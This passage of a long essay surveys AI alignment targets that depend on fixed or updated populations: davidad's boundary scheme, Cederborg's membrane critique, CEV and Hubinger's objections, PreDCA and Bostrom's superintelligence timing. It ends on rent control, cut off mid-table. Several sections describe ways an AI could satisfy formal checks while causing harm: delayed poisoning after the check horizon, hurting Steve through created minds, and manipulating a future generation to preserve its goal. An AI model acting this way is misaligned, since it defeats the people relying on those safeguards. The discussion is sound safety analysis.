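A short horizon makes delayed harm easier. If the AI's plan lasts a week and the software checks only that week, the drums of poisonous waste need to stay sealed for only eight days to pass the check, instead of more than a century. When they leak, they poison people who were already on the list.

Nothing after the timer affects the AI's reward, so it would not be aiming at this harm, but it would also have no reason to pay for better drums. The next plan has a new list, but its AI did not bury the drums, and on davidad's account failing to help is not a breach. The poisoning would therefore not count against either plan.

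The obvious remedy is to let the AI act for a week but check the consequences for much longer. The choice of list then matters again, because a check that ran to 2100 with a list drawn up in 2025 would cover only about 13 percent of the people alive at the end. A long check therefore needs a tracking constraint. It also needs predictions about the distant future, which may be too uncertain for many useful plans to pass. davidad's penalty for changing the world too much might apply when the drums were buried. But laying new water pipes also changes the world, so somebody would have to specify which changes are dangerous.

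A commenter on *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* describes a slower disaster in which an AI automates the whole economy, waits until people can no longer run it themselves, and then stops maintaining it. Everyone dies without the AI breaching anyone's boundaries. The compiler replied that if the AI had promised to support people, breaking the promise would be a kind of theft.

An AI with a one-week horizon would not plan this, but a few hundred weekly plans could make people just as dependent without any AI intending it. The timer would then stop the maintenance automatically unless people had the next plan ready. davidad's separate goals of supplying necessities such as clean water would help if each new plan included them.

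### Hurting Steve without breaching his membrane

*A necessary Membrane formalism feature* (Thomas Cederborg, 2024) disputes the assumption, made by the proposals so far, that a person with an intact boundary is mostly safe. Its example is a man called Steve, whose membrane is so strong that the AI cannot affect anything he does or experiences, or learn anything about what goes on inside him. If the AI wants to hurt Steve, it can still create minds that he would care about and hurt them without telling him. It doesn't need to read Steve's thoughts to choose them, because someone who knew him before the AI existed and wants to hurt him could tell it which minds to make.

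If the created minds can suffer, the attack is terrible even if Steve cannot be hurt by what he never learns about. These minds are also successors, so a snapshot constraint would not protect them, but a tracking constraint that counted artificial minds would forbid the AI to hurt them.

Cederborg accepts that designers can patch this hole, but argues that an AI cleverer than them will find others that no human could have thought of, just as it might find a way out of a box that people believed was secure. Training the AI to respect membranes does not help either. As long as there is some way to hurt Steve without piercing his membrane, the AI can want both to hurt him and to leave the membrane intact. To protect Steve reliably, designers therefore have to prevent the AI from wanting to hurt him.

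Cederborg extends Steve's membrane to the decision about which preferences concerning Steve an AI adopts. The AI is autonomous and takes its goals from billions of people under the same rules for each. Steve would have a meaningful influence on the AI's preferences about Steve, and Bob on its preferences about Bob. These claims do not conflict in the way that claims on a shared concern can. Extending the membrane to everything Steve cares about would not work, because other people care about some of the same things. If Steve and a neighbor want an AI to treat a historic monument in opposite ways, it cannot respect both claims.

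Cederborg presents the extension as necessary but far from sufficient. The AI could still treat the monument in a way that Steve hates. In many designs, it would also be unclear whether Steve's influence was enough to count. The test is useful mainly for rejecting designs that clearly fail it. Cederborg's main example of such a design is an AI that does what humanity as a group wants.

A commenter on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* doubts that any precise definition of a membrane can work. They argue that a narrow membrane would leave easy ways to torture someone without piercing it, while one wide enough to be safe would overlap with everyone else's. Another commenter replied that this was a claim about all possible definitions, made without a step-by-step argument. The reply is fair, but nobody in the exchange produced a definition that avoids both problems.

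Cederborg limits the argument to clever AIs that already want to hurt someone. A boxed AI with a week to plan a water supply has little reason to make minds for Bob. But if it secretly wanted to hurt Steve, davidad's scheme would face the same difficulty, because people would have written the criteria and a cleverer system would be looking for plans that satisfied them.

davidad also wants plans that leave everyone better off than they would be without superintelligence. Cederborg replied that no plan could do this for two fanatics who each considered the other a heretic and could not tolerate an AI that let heretics go unpunished. Extending this requirement to successors would make the problem worse, because any of them might grow up to be such a fanatic.

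Cederborg's extension raises the snapshot question again because, as Cederborg writes, "at some point a decision is made" about the AI's preferences. If this happens only once, at launch, people born later have no influence on the AI's preferences about them. A preference for punishing heretics names nobody, so it would apply to a heretic born in 2060 as much as to one alive at launch. The minds created to hurt Steve are even worse off, because the AI decides its preferences about them before they exist. To include successors, the AI would have to reconsider its preferences whenever somebody new appeared, and someone else would have to represent each newborn.

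### Later developments

davidad's list remains influential. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) still uses it to sort research agendas by the problems they could address. davidad himself has since changed course. Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* reports that he no longer directs Safeguarded AI, the British government-funded programme built around his approach, and that he announced a different one in April 2026.

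He now relies more on what AI systems value. In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, a 2026 conversation with Vals, he says language models have learned enough about human values from human writing that their further development will probably go well. He still puts the risk at 5 to 8 percent, which he considers unacceptable. He also thinks it would be a mistake for recognizably human systems to keep control of the far future.

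He told Vals that he expects independent minds to agree on avoiding coercion but not on "one human, one vote", because it is hard to identify individuals in general. A rule that protects boundaries also depends on identifying individuals. If two digital minds share most of their memories, somebody has to decide whether they have one boundary or two before either a fixed list or an updated one can include them.

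## AI goals computed from the people alive at launch

Some proposals go further than forbidding an AI to harm a list of people, and use the list to decide what the AI should want. The best known is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a superintelligent AI should do what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster and had become more like the people they hoped to be. "Humankind" means the people alive when the AI makes the calculation. About 120 years later all of them will be dead, and the AI may still be carrying out their wishes among people whose wishes were not included in the calculation.

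### What the AI would calculate

In Yudkowsky's first example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls taking box A Fred's decision and having box B his volition, because Fred would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was. Extrapolating a volition means working out what someone would choose with more knowledge, time to think or self-control. The result can differ greatly from what the person says now. Suppose Fred has decided to kill a man he hates, but also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and would be horrified by his decision if the hatred faded. Yudkowsky would not count the killing as part of Fred's volition.

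The AI would also estimate how people would influence one another as they learned. It would give less weight to a wish that was unpredictable, contradicted itself, or had changed so much that the present person could hardly understand it.

The AI then acts where the volitions cohere, meaning that many people's extrapolated wishes agree strongly and few people strongly disagree. This differs from a majority vote because a weak, confused preference among 60 percent of people may lose to a strong, clear one among 10 percent. Yudkowsky also makes it easier to block an action than to start one. The more narrowly the AI would steer the future, the more agreement it needs.

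The AI leaves a matter alone where people would not agree about it. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in an online encyclopedia that Yudkowsky helped to found, gives the example that nearly everyone might want protection from an AI that turns people into paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings, so the AI should provide the protection and let people choose their own pizza. The entry also advises against making CEV the goal of a first superintelligent AI, because CEV is too hard to get right. A simpler AI should deal with the immediate danger first. If that took thirty years, the base population (the people whose volitions go into the calculation) would be whoever was alive then.

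### Why start from the living

Yudkowsky wanted a procedure that would give people no motive to fight over who builds the AI. If every project would run the same calculation over the same people, it matters less which project finishes first. Arbital gives the related example of Alice, who cannot easily persuade Carol and Dennis that the AI should follow her volition and ignore Bob's. They may all settle on including everyone because it is the obvious choice, which game theorists call a Schelling point.

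Computing an AI's goals from the people alive at launch is convenient because they include everyone who can now help or obstruct the project. A group limited to the project's contributors would be just as simple to define, but everyone else would have a reason to resist it. Excluding the dead and animals doesn't create this problem because they cannot resist.

An AI following CEV would still consult the dead or protect animals, even if they were left out of the base, if living people would want that on reflection. Programmers who added animals to the base themselves might be making a mistake that people would later regret, especially as nobody knows what an extrapolated wasp would want. Arbital argues that even a small group that strongly objected to hurting animals should be able to prevent it, because few others would gain much from it.

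Taken alone, this argument would also justify a much smaller base. The contributors could use only their own volitions and promise that these would include concern for everyone else if such concern was right. But the project needs the agreement of people outside it, and they would not trust that promise. People who do not exist yet cannot object to anything, so the need for agreement gives nobody a reason to include them. They have to rely on the concern of the living, even though the outsiders would not rely on the concern of the contributors.

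Computing an AI's goals from the people alive at launch is awkward for coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which is supposed to protect the future from the AI's inventors. Arbital discusses what the ancient Greeks could have done, had they invented superintelligence, to avoid ruining the future for everyone after them. If they had written down their values as they stood, they might have asked for glorious deaths in battle. CEV is meant to do better by including how knowledge and argument would have changed their minds.

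### Hubinger's objections

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, considers the choice of starting population the biggest open question about CEV. On the forum LessWrong in early 2025, he agreed that the procedure should give people nothing to fight over, but argued that starting with all living humans does not achieve this.

Someone can manipulate the set of people alive at launch without breaking any law or harming anyone. Suppose a village has two factions of 50 people each, and no children are born before the launch. A rich supporter of one faction pays for medical care that cuts its death rate from 2 percent a year to 1 percent. After 20 years that faction has 41 survivors and the other has 33, so its share of the set has risen from 50 to 55 percent.

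An optimizer under a snapshot constraint gains from deaths after launch. Under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the gain comes instead from changing who is alive before launch. If the AI calculates its goal only once, later deaths don't change that goal.

Hubinger also objects that chance decides who counts. People are born and die all the time, so a launch at noon would include a different set of people than a launch at midnight, and he doubts that such accidents should matter morally. He would even ask whether humans in other Everett branches should count. These are parallel histories that, under one interpretation of quantum mechanics, exist wherever a chance event could have gone another way.

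His broadest worry is about "tyrannies of the present", in which living people adopt policies radically unjust to future people, or to people who could have existed but never will. By 2100, an AI that calculated its goal in 2025 would be following the wishes of a very old minority, about 13 percent of the population.

These objections matter only if different populations would produce different answers. Some defenders of CEV expect the same result from a saint and a sinner, because the calculation is supposed to find what human nature has in common. In that case nobody could gain by tampering with the list. Critics reply that modern Europeans would probably hate the CEV of the Europeans alive in 1300. Nobody can run these calculations, so there is little evidence to decide between the two views. One participant in Hubinger's thread rejected CEV because they expected values to diverge as people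 became more capable. Another thought that even among people with similar ideals, small differences in procedure could lead to very different futures, each worth less than a tenth as much as the other by the other's standards.

Hubinger does not think current alignment work has to settle any of this. He argues that by the time the question is practical, people will either have AIs they can trust to think about it or be in serious trouble whatever they decide.

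### Deciding who counts before deciding what to do

As a tentative remedy, Hubinger proposes that the AI first extrapolate the volitions of present people, but only to decide which possible beings should count as humans. It would then run CEV on that whole class and take its goal from the result. The class could include the dead, the unborn and people who never exist, since the AI would need only a description of each mind.

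If the remedy works, prolonging a sympathetic person's life no longer adds a vote to the second calculation, because that person would have been in the class anyway. Prolonging a life could still influence the first calculation, so the supporter in the village might pay for the care of people whose view of who is human suits the supporter's aims. Hubinger accepts that present people might choose the same procedure under ordinary CEV, but he prefers to fix it in advance because that would remove bad incentives before launch.

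In the second step, possible people vastly outnumber living ones, so if each counts equally, the living will hardly affect the result. One commenter worried that humans from very odd branches could outweigh everyone here. The AI would need to weight people differently, and whoever set the weights would have much of the power that the remedy was supposed to take away from the builders.

Max H, in *All of Max H's Comments + Replies*, prefers to leave the question of whom to include to coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) itself. The AI would start with nearly all living humans above some threshold of development, then let that set grow or shrink as its members would want on reflection. Max H points out that people already have many reasons to seek power and spread their values. A procedure fixed in advance might add another, because a faction that disliked it would want to take control before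 launch and change it. But if the set can shrink, 90 percent of its members might want to expel the rest. Infants below the threshold would also depend on its members to let them in.

Another commenter questioned whether fixing the procedure would help much, since people too selfish to extend the class themselves would probably get hundreds of other things wrong too. This is persuasive about selfish people, but it does not address Hubinger's point about incentives. Even generous people might keep their friends alive longer if this gave their friends' values more influence.

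### A list with a date

Randall gave the most direct defense of a snapshot in *All of Martin Randall's Comments + Replies*. He answered the charge of manipulation by saying that people can already change who is alive through war and murder, and evil people already have reasons to do so. This only partly answers Hubinger, because prolonging some lives is legal and much harder to condemn than murder.

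Randall then suggested using everyone alive at "some specific UTC timestamp", meaning an exact moment in standard world time. Otherwise, he argued, the calculation might never settle, because people would keep being born, maturing and dying while the AI worked on it. (Neither his archive nor Max H's dates the replies, but both place them beside comments on events of early 2025.)

A timestamp makes the AI's calculation easier, but births and deaths alone do not show that an updated calculation is impossible. At the rates projected for 2026, about four people are born and two die every second, so an AI that restarted after each change would never get beyond the first fraction of a second of work. But it need not restart each time. If nearly everyone would want protection from the paperclip AI, six births and deaths among 8 billion people will not change the answer. Population changes matter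 more where opinion is evenly balanced, but under CEV the AI would not act in those cases anyway. It could also wait a year before checking whether its answers still held.

A timestamp guards better against manipulation if the date has already passed when it is announced. Announcing a future date gives every faction time to keep its supporters alive and have more children, but no faction can change who qualifies under a past date. Whoever picks the date could still choose one before a war that killed many of their supporters, or after one that killed many of their opponents. Agreeing on a simple rule, such as midnight at the start of the launch year, would leave less room for this.

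The main harm is to people who come later, since a list of people compiled a year before launch would already omit every baby born during that year.

### PreDCA and the user's past

PreDCA (precursor detection, classification and assistance) is designed to take an AI's goal from the period before the AI began to run. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, proposed it in 2022. The AI first looks for its precursors, which are agents that could have prevented it from existing. It then identifies its human user among them, infers what that user was trying to achieve from their actions in that earlier period, and adopts that goal.

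To infer the goal, the AI compares goals that could explain the user's behavior. For each possible goal U, it calculates a weight of roughly

weight(U) = 2^(−K(U)) / Pr(a random way of behaving does at least as well by U as the user did)

where K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest description of U. The AI thus favors goals that are simple and that the user pursued unusually well. Suppose the user watered her garden every dry evening. "Keep the garden alive" might take 30 bits to describe, and only one random way of behaving in 2⁵⁰ might do as well by it. The weight is then 2²⁰, or about a million. A goal that just listed her exact movements might take 100 bits, and one way of behaving in 2¹⁰⁰ might match it. Its weight is 1, so the AI concludes that she cared about the garden.

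Computing the goal from the people alive at launch guards against an AI that tampers with its own instructions. An AI that learns its goal from a person's ratings may gain by seizing the rating button or changing what the person likes. PreDCA has no rating button, and it infers the goal from the user's past actions, which the AI cannot change by altering her now.

The AI still has to discover what she did. A commenter on a summary of the protocol asked what would happen if someone destroyed the evidence or planted false evidence. The summary's author answered that a sufficiently capable AI would notice traces of the interference, but the commenter was not convinced that enough traces would always survive. The goal also depends on the AI having a correct picture of the world. If the AI came to believe that some other being had created it, it might adopt that being's goal.

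The calculation leaves out the user's life after launch. Suppose she had no interest in children when the AI started, but has a daughter ten years later. The AI still has the goal it inferred from her earlier behavior. If that behavior showed that she valued being able to change her mind, the AI may give weight to her new wishes for that reason. Otherwise it may treat her objections as an obstacle.

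An AI that wants what the user wanted will keep pursuing it after she dies, whereas a rule against harming her could lapse. If she wanted a flourishing garden, the AI will tend it for centuries, even if her great-grandchildren need the land for houses. If she mainly wanted her own comfort, it will work hard to keep her alive, and after she dies it may care little about what happens to anyone else. PreDCA therefore needs a user who already cares about other people, because they affect the goal only through her. CEV also depends on whether the people it draws on care about others, but there are 8 billion of them, and their indifference or cruelty may partly cancel out.

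### Whether the living care enough

Randall thinks this dependence is acceptable. Each member's preferences about past and future people go into CEV, and in his view that "should be sufficient to prevent radical injustice". He gives the same answer for animals, fetuses, AIs and spirits, but admits that the result may not be perfectly fair. Another participant in Hubinger's thread argues that people value being able to change over time, so a goal computed from their values would allow later people to change too.

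An imaginary island can be used to test this. When the AI calculates its goal, the island has 100 inhabitants, and 80 of them care about later generations while 20 do not. The AI could bury the island's toxic waste in cheap drums, which would save everyone work but poison the water when the drums eventually leaked. The 20 each want this with a strength of 5, for a total of 100. The other 80 each oppose it with a strength of 4 if the victims would be the islanders' children.

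Yudkowsky gives no formula for combining wishes, so the table uses a simple sum. It compares concern that halves with each generation to concern that stays constant.

| Who drinks the water | Opposition if concern halves | Opposition if concern never fades |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 320 | 320 |
| Grandchildren | 160 | 320 |
| Great-grandchildren | 80 | 320 |
| Three generations after that | 10 | 320 |

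If concern halves with each generation, the children and grandchildren are safe, but the great-grandchildren are not, because the opposition on their behalf is only 80 and the support for the plan is 100. If 100 great-grandchildren could take part themselves, each opposing the plan with a strength of 10, they would add 1,000 to the opposition and easily stop the plan. The islanders do care about their great-grandchildren, but much less than the great-grandchildren would care about not drinking poison.

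CEV is more protective than simple addition, because the AI would need broad agreement before it buried anything, and 20 people out of 100 are too few. But the 20 might bury the drums themselves. The AI would also need enough agreement to stop them, and people may care too little about victims six generations away to provide it. The AI would then do nothing, which would allow the poisoning to happen.

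The result therefore depends largely on how the 80 would change if they thought for longer. Parfit's argument about the broken glass, that an injury matters no less because the victim is not yet born, might persuade them to stop discounting distant generations. The right-hand column would then apply, and the waste would stay out of the ground. This is the best case for Randall's view, and it does not require most people to care. Suppose only 20 islanders cared, with a strength of 4, and the cheap drums would save the other 80 so little work that they wanted them with a strength of 0.5. The plan would still lose by 80 to 40.

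A strong minority can also be malicious. Arbital's argument about animals draws on Bostrom's "parliamentary model", in which delegates bargain and spend their influence on what matters most to them. In its original form, if the bargaining fails, a delegate picked at random becomes dictator. Thomas Cederborg, who also devised the case of Steve and his membrane, found a serious flaw in this. Suppose that one delegate in 100 wants to create a hell for others, and that hell is 100 times as bad as the best outcome is good. The value of the lottery to an ordinary delegate is at most

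0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

Ordinary delegates would rather have nothing than face the lottery, so the malicious one can demand nearly everything in return for sparing them. In a note added to the Arbital entry in 2023, Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason not to start from such a lottery.

The flaw is just as dangerous for successors. If one islander wanted to torture people born after launch, the islanders who cared most about those people would have the most to lose, and so would give up the most to prevent it. The successors would have no delegate in the bargaining. A different starting point for the bargaining could remove this threat, but only if it ruled out harm to people who were not present.

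People who care about their successors can also bind them directly. Suppose that 70 of the 80 caring islanders keep a weekly holy day and want their descendants to keep it forever, each with a strength of 3. The other 10 think that descendants should decide for themselves, each with a strength of 5, and the remaining 20 islanders do not mind. Adding these strengths gives 210 for the permanent holy day and 50 against. The result is so lopsided because the 70 care about later generations and want what they believe is good for those generations.

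Yudkowsky's rules offer some defense here, because they require much more agreement to impose a particular way of life, which steers the future narrowly, than to prevent a poisoning. The AI should also leave options open where it cannot predict what people would decide. The 70 might lose their certainty if they knew more. But if they would still want the holy day after such reflection, the AI has no further reason to doubt them, and their descendants cannot outvote them or wait for them to change their minds. Concern for successors therefore protects them better against poisoning than against unwanted rules.

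The islanders could avoid this by wanting later people to choose for themselves. CEV allows the calculation to rewrite or replace itself, so the people on the original list could turn the snapshot into a tracking goal by telling the AI to recalculate its goal every ten years from whoever was then alive. However, a minority that strongly objected might prevent the change, because blocking an action is easier than getting one approved. The programmers could instead make recalculation the default and require broad agreement to stop it.

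That would help successors, but it would also make Hubinger's problem of manipulation permanent and give the AI a reason to manipulate people too. If its current goal included the holy day, the surest way to preserve that part of the goal would be to make sure the next generation grew up loving the day. The AI could do that without harming anyone, through good schools, free festivals and generous support for devout families.

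## Bostrom's timing of superintelligence for existing people only

An AI that must not harm the people on a fixed list becomes less constrained as they die. But a planner who wants to save those people has fewer left to save with each death, and so may take large risks to act quickly. Nick Bostrom has calculated how large those risks could be if the planner hopes to save them with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Such an AI might cure aging, but it might also kill everyone.

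*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares launching superintelligence to heart surgery. The patient could die during the operation but will die before long without it, so waiting for a better surgeon is also dangerous. About 170,000 people die every day, and a later launch would come too late for those who die in the meantime.

Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist, which philosophers call a person-affecting standpoint. He adopts it for the sake of analysis and leaves for future work the impersonal standpoint, which also counts people whose existence depends on what happens now.

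### Launch now or never

Bostrom assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year, they would have about 1,400. Suppose the launch has a probability x of killing everybody immediately. It lengthens the average remaining life if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97 percent.

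The general version uses the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, m0 and m1, and weights for the quality of life before and after, q0 and q1. Under a constant death rate, average remaining life is 1 divided by that rate. Not launching is therefore worth q0/m0, and launching is worth (1 − x) × q1/m1. Launching is better if

x < 1 − (q0 × m1)/(q1 × m0)

If life after the launch is also twice as good, the limit rises to 98.6 percent. If superintelligence adds only 20 years of life, the limit is 33 percent if quality of life stays the same and 67 percent if life is twice as good.

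### How long to wait

The planner can also delay the launch while researchers make the AI safer. Let p0 be the risk of catastrophe today, and suppose that it falls continuously at a rate s. (A fall of 10 percent a year gives an s of 0.105.) If the launch happens after t years, the average remaining life is

E(t) = (1 − exp(−m0t))/m0 + exp(−m0t) × (1 − p0 exp(−st))/m1

The first part is the time people live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until then, times the chance that the launch goes well, times 1,400 years. The best launch date is

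t* = (1/s) × ln(p0(m0 + s)/(m0 − m1))

or immediately, if this is negative. Put another way, the planner should wait until the risk has fallen to (m0 − m1)/(m0 + s) and then launch. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, that level is 18.6 percent. A planner who starts at 20 percent reaches it in eight months, and one who starts at 50 percent reaches it in a little over nine years. Both then accept almost a one-in-five chance of killing everyone.

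| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | at once | at once | at once | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | at once | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |

These are Bostrom's figures except in the top right corner, where he prints 14.3 years. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* noticed that the formula gives 31.4.

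Delays are short when safety improves quickly, because the work is soon done. They can also be short when safety improves slowly, because waiting reduces the risk little while people keep dying.

Discounting the future usually lengthens the delay, since most of the 1,400 years lie far ahead while the risk of death is immediate. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, a planner facing a 50 percent risk that falls by 1 percent a year waits 29 years instead of launching at once. If life after the launch would be much better as well as longer, discounting can shorten the delay, because an impatient planner wants the better life to start soon.

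In a more detailed model, Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up once developers have a finished system to study. The best plan is then often to build the system quickly and pause for a few months or years before deploying it, which he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good, and says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

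### The cost of a year's delay

In Bostrom's timing model, 22 percent of the cohort dies during a ten-year delay. At today's actual death rate of a little under 0.8 percent a year, about 8 percent would die. This is the same error as in the constant-risk model, and here it makes the planner launch too early. With the actual death rate in the formula, a planner who starts at a 20 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year should wait about 11 years instead of eight months, and launch at a risk of about 6 percent. In practice the wait would be slightly shorter, because the death rate rises as the cohort ages. The 97 percent result does not change, since it depends only on the average years remaining.

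Slower attrition would make the planner more patient still. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that, within five years and without superintelligence, medicine will slow age-related decline by 90 percent. Waiting 50 years for safer AI might then lead to no more deaths than waiting less than ten years does now. One commenter complained that he never estimates how likely such medicine is, although it could change his results considerably.

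The AI waits for its protected cohort to die, while Bostrom's planner tries to bring about superintelligence before too many existing people die. Medicine that extended lives would therefore make waiting less rewarding for the AI and less harmful by the planner's standard. Neither gives any weight to successors. The AI harms them after the cohort has died, and the planner may prevent them from existing.

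About 1.3 billion babies would be born during a ten-year delay. Most would have long lives ahead of them and would benefit from a safer launch, but the planner gives this benefit no weight. The planner also disregards that a failed launch would kill these children and prevent all later generations. Any benefits superintelligence might bring to people born later are ignored too.

A tracking rule, which would add each baby to the calculation at birth, is only a partial remedy. It would count the children alive at the launch, but not the people who would never be born if the launch failed.

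### Old and young

People also differ in how long they should want to wait. If the risk again falls by 10 percent a year, the same formula implies that an old person with a 1-in-10 chance of dying each year should accept a launch at any risk below 48 percent. A healthy 20-year-old already has the death rate they would have after a successful launch, so they lose almost nothing by waiting until they are older.

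Bostrom adds that people who are sick or poor have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch, so giving extra weight to the worst off makes the best date earlier. The best date is later on the view that a life is complete at about 70, because the old have little to gain and the young could lose decades. Bostrom doubts this view, since people may want few extra years in old age mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness.

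Another commenter asked whether the launch would ever happen. If the best delay is three years when calculated this year, it might still be three years when recalculated next year for everyone then alive. This does not happen in Bostrom's model, because the risk falls during the year and the level of risk at which to launch depends on death rates, not on who is alive. As long as the new population has the same death rate, the best launch date stays the same.

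Repeated delay is a more realistic worry if the people in charge are always young and healthy enough to prefer waiting decades. By then, others may have replaced them and have their own reasons to wait. Bostrom expects competition between developers to prevent this in most cases, but perhaps not if a single developer or an international body controls the timing.

### Giving later generations some weight

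Now suppose that the planner also cares about people who do not exist yet. The following numbers are invented. If humanity survives, each person alive today will be followed by 100 later people who live 80 years each, or 8,000 years of life in total, with or without superintelligence. The planner gives each of those years a weight w, compared with 1 for a year of a living person's life. Launching now is then better than never launching if

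(1 − x) × (1,400 + 8,000w) > 40 + 8,000w

A hundred successors per person may be far too few. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) cites Bostrom's conservative estimate that 10¹⁶ more people could live on Earth, which is about 1.2 million for each person alive today.

| Weight on a later person's year | Acceptable risk, 100 successors each | Acceptable risk, 1.2 million successors each |
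|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 97% |
| 1% | 92% | 0.14% |
| 10% | 62% | 0.014% |
| 100% | 14% | 0.0014% |

Giving weight to later generations can raise the acceptable risk of launching superintelligence, because they may also need rescuing. Suppose that without superintelligence there is a 50 percent chance that some other disaster prevents all later lives, and that a successful launch removes this danger. With 100 successors each counted at full weight, the acceptable risk rises from 14 to 57 percent. But this only compares launching now with never launching. If waiting makes the AI safer, very long delays can be justified from the impersonal standpoint, as Bostrom argued in 2003.

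A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* tested a more modest concern for later generations, in which people are willing to give up a tenth of their own life expectancy to make those generations safer. With a 20 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year, the delay grows from eight months to 11 years, and the average remaining life drops from 1,120 years to 1,008. The delay is then at least four years in every case in Bostrom's table.

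### Killing 97 percent to save the rest

In a footnote, Bostrom allows readers to treat the risk of catastrophe as the expected share of the population that dies. The same commenter pointed out that killing 97 percent of people for certain, to give the other 3 percent 1,400 years each, then scores the same as a 97 percent risk of killing everybody. Both give an average of 42 years, which is better than the 40 expected without superintelligence. Most people would find the certain killing monstrous. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about later generations should think the gamble is worse, because the surviving 3 percent could rebuild, while the gamble would probably leave no one alive.

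Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, not what risk is acceptable. He added that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, even if the numbers are the same, and that some people object to such unequal outcomes.

Both distinctions are reasonable, but they explain what is wrong with the killing, not why the gamble would be acceptable. The commenter also pointed out that the timing model has the same problem. If the initial risk is 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, the planner launches while the risk is still 32 percent, although waiting a few more decades would have removed most of it.

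### What existing people want

Even a planner who counts only existing people might have to consider more than the length and quality of their lives. Jan Kulveit objected in another comment that people also want to live in a world they understand, and want their children to be happy and the world to continue.

Bostrom answered that he does consider love for one's family. A grandmother may want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but her grandchildren may want an earlier one for hers, so the effects roughly cancel. In his view, the wish that the world not end belongs in a separate analysis of how to minimize extinction risk. AI might help people understand the world by explaining it.

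The argument about families applies only to people who are already alive. A woman may care about grandchildren who are not yet born, but they cannot care about her in return, so nothing offsets her wish for a later launch. How much this matters depends on how strongly people care about their successors, as was also true when an AI took its goal from the wishes of living people.

Commenters disagreed about how much people care about future generations. One cited falling birth rates and a survey in which people, when asked directly, did not consider extinction uniquely bad. Another replied that governments plan for nuclear waste over hundreds of years. The table suggests that even weak concern would be enough to rule out haste if it grew with the number of future people, but most people's concern probably does not grow that way. It is then more realistic to assume that people would give up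 a tenth of their life expectancy, which still rules out haste.

### Consent and the choice of standpoint

Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls Bostrom's statement about adopting the person-affecting standpoint a "deniability clause" that would let Bostrom disown reckless recommendations as mere results of a calculation. Häggström thinks most people would reject even a 1 percent risk of dying in an AI disaster in exchange for living to 1,000, and is shocked that Bostrom's paper does not discuss their consent. He would require a solid majority of the world's population to agree. In his 2025 paper, he had rejected an individual veto because it would stop every project that affects many people.

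A vote would answer the charge that a small elite is gambling with everyone's lives, but it would not represent later generations, since only living people could take part. In the same paper, Häggström called arguments about future generations an impractical detour, because the threat to people alive now seemed reason enough for caution. Bostrom's calculation shows that this threat may not be reason enough if those people stand to gain 1,360 years each.

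Bostrom told his critics that he would not argue that the person-affecting standpoint is correct. He said it might be one part of a more complex view, or one faction in a "moral parliament". He thinks it is useful to work out separately what each part implies, and he compared this to his older papers, which mostly took the impersonal standpoint. He also said the analysis could inform a decision no matter who made it, and conceded that people might quote it carelessly.

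Studying one standpoint at a time is normal in philosophy, and Bostrom states the restriction in the paper's title, introduction and conclusion. But the sentence that calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" omits this restriction and is easy to quote alone, so the critics have some reason to worry about how policymakers will use it.

One of them observed that earlier generations, using the same reasoning, would have risked everything for a slim chance of immortality. Suppose people in 1600 had 30 years left on average, and an alchemist offered them an elixir with a 3 percent chance of giving everybody 1,400 years and a 97 percent chance of killing them all. The elixir would have raised their average remaining life to 42 years, so the simple model would have favored drinking it, even though nobody alive today would probably have been born.

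## Landlords and tenants with protected rents

In many cities, a landlord earns more once a protected tenant leaves. Under rent control with vacancy decontrol, the law limits rent increases for a sitting tenant but lets the landlord charge the next tenant the market rent. *Tenancy rent control* (Arnott, 2003) lists Spain, Switzerland, Ontario, Los Angeles and most major Indian cities among the places with such rules.

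Suppose a tenant pays $1,500 a month for an apartment that would rent for $3,000 on the open market. The landlord expects her to stay another five years. If he waits for her to leave, he forgoes $18,000 a year, or $90,000 in total, ignoring interest and later changes in rent.

The landlord could instead pay the tenant $40,000 to leave now, or try to evict her without a lawful reason. An eviction attempt costs $15,000 in fees. If she fights it and wins, she stays and the landlord also pays a $40,000 penalty.

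| Landlord's choice | Expected gain compared with waiting |
|---|---|
| Pay her $40,000 to leave | $50,000 |
| Evict, if she has a 50% chance of winning | $10,000 |
| Evict, if she has a 10% chance of winning | $62,000 |

The landlord's best choice is to pay the tenant to leave if she can defend herself, and to evict her if she can't. But a tenant who means to stay five years would need $90,000 to cover the rent on a similar apartment, so she will refuse $40,000. A tenant who secretly plans to move in a year will accept it, and the landlord will have paid $40,000 to gain $18,000.

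### San Francisco's 1994 vote

San Francisco introduced rent control in 1979 but exempted owner-occupied buildings with four apartments or fewer. In November 1994, voters narrowly removed that exemption for buildings built before 1980. Tenants in a small building from 1978 gained protection, while tenants in a similar building from 1982 did not.

*The Effects of Rent Control Expansion on Tenants, Landlords, and Inequality* (Diamond, McQuade and Qian, 2019) uses address records to follow both groups of tenants from the end of 1993. The table shows the average share still living at the same address in each period.

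| Period | Without rent control | With rent control |
|---|---|---|
| 1994–1999 | 54.1% | 56.3% |
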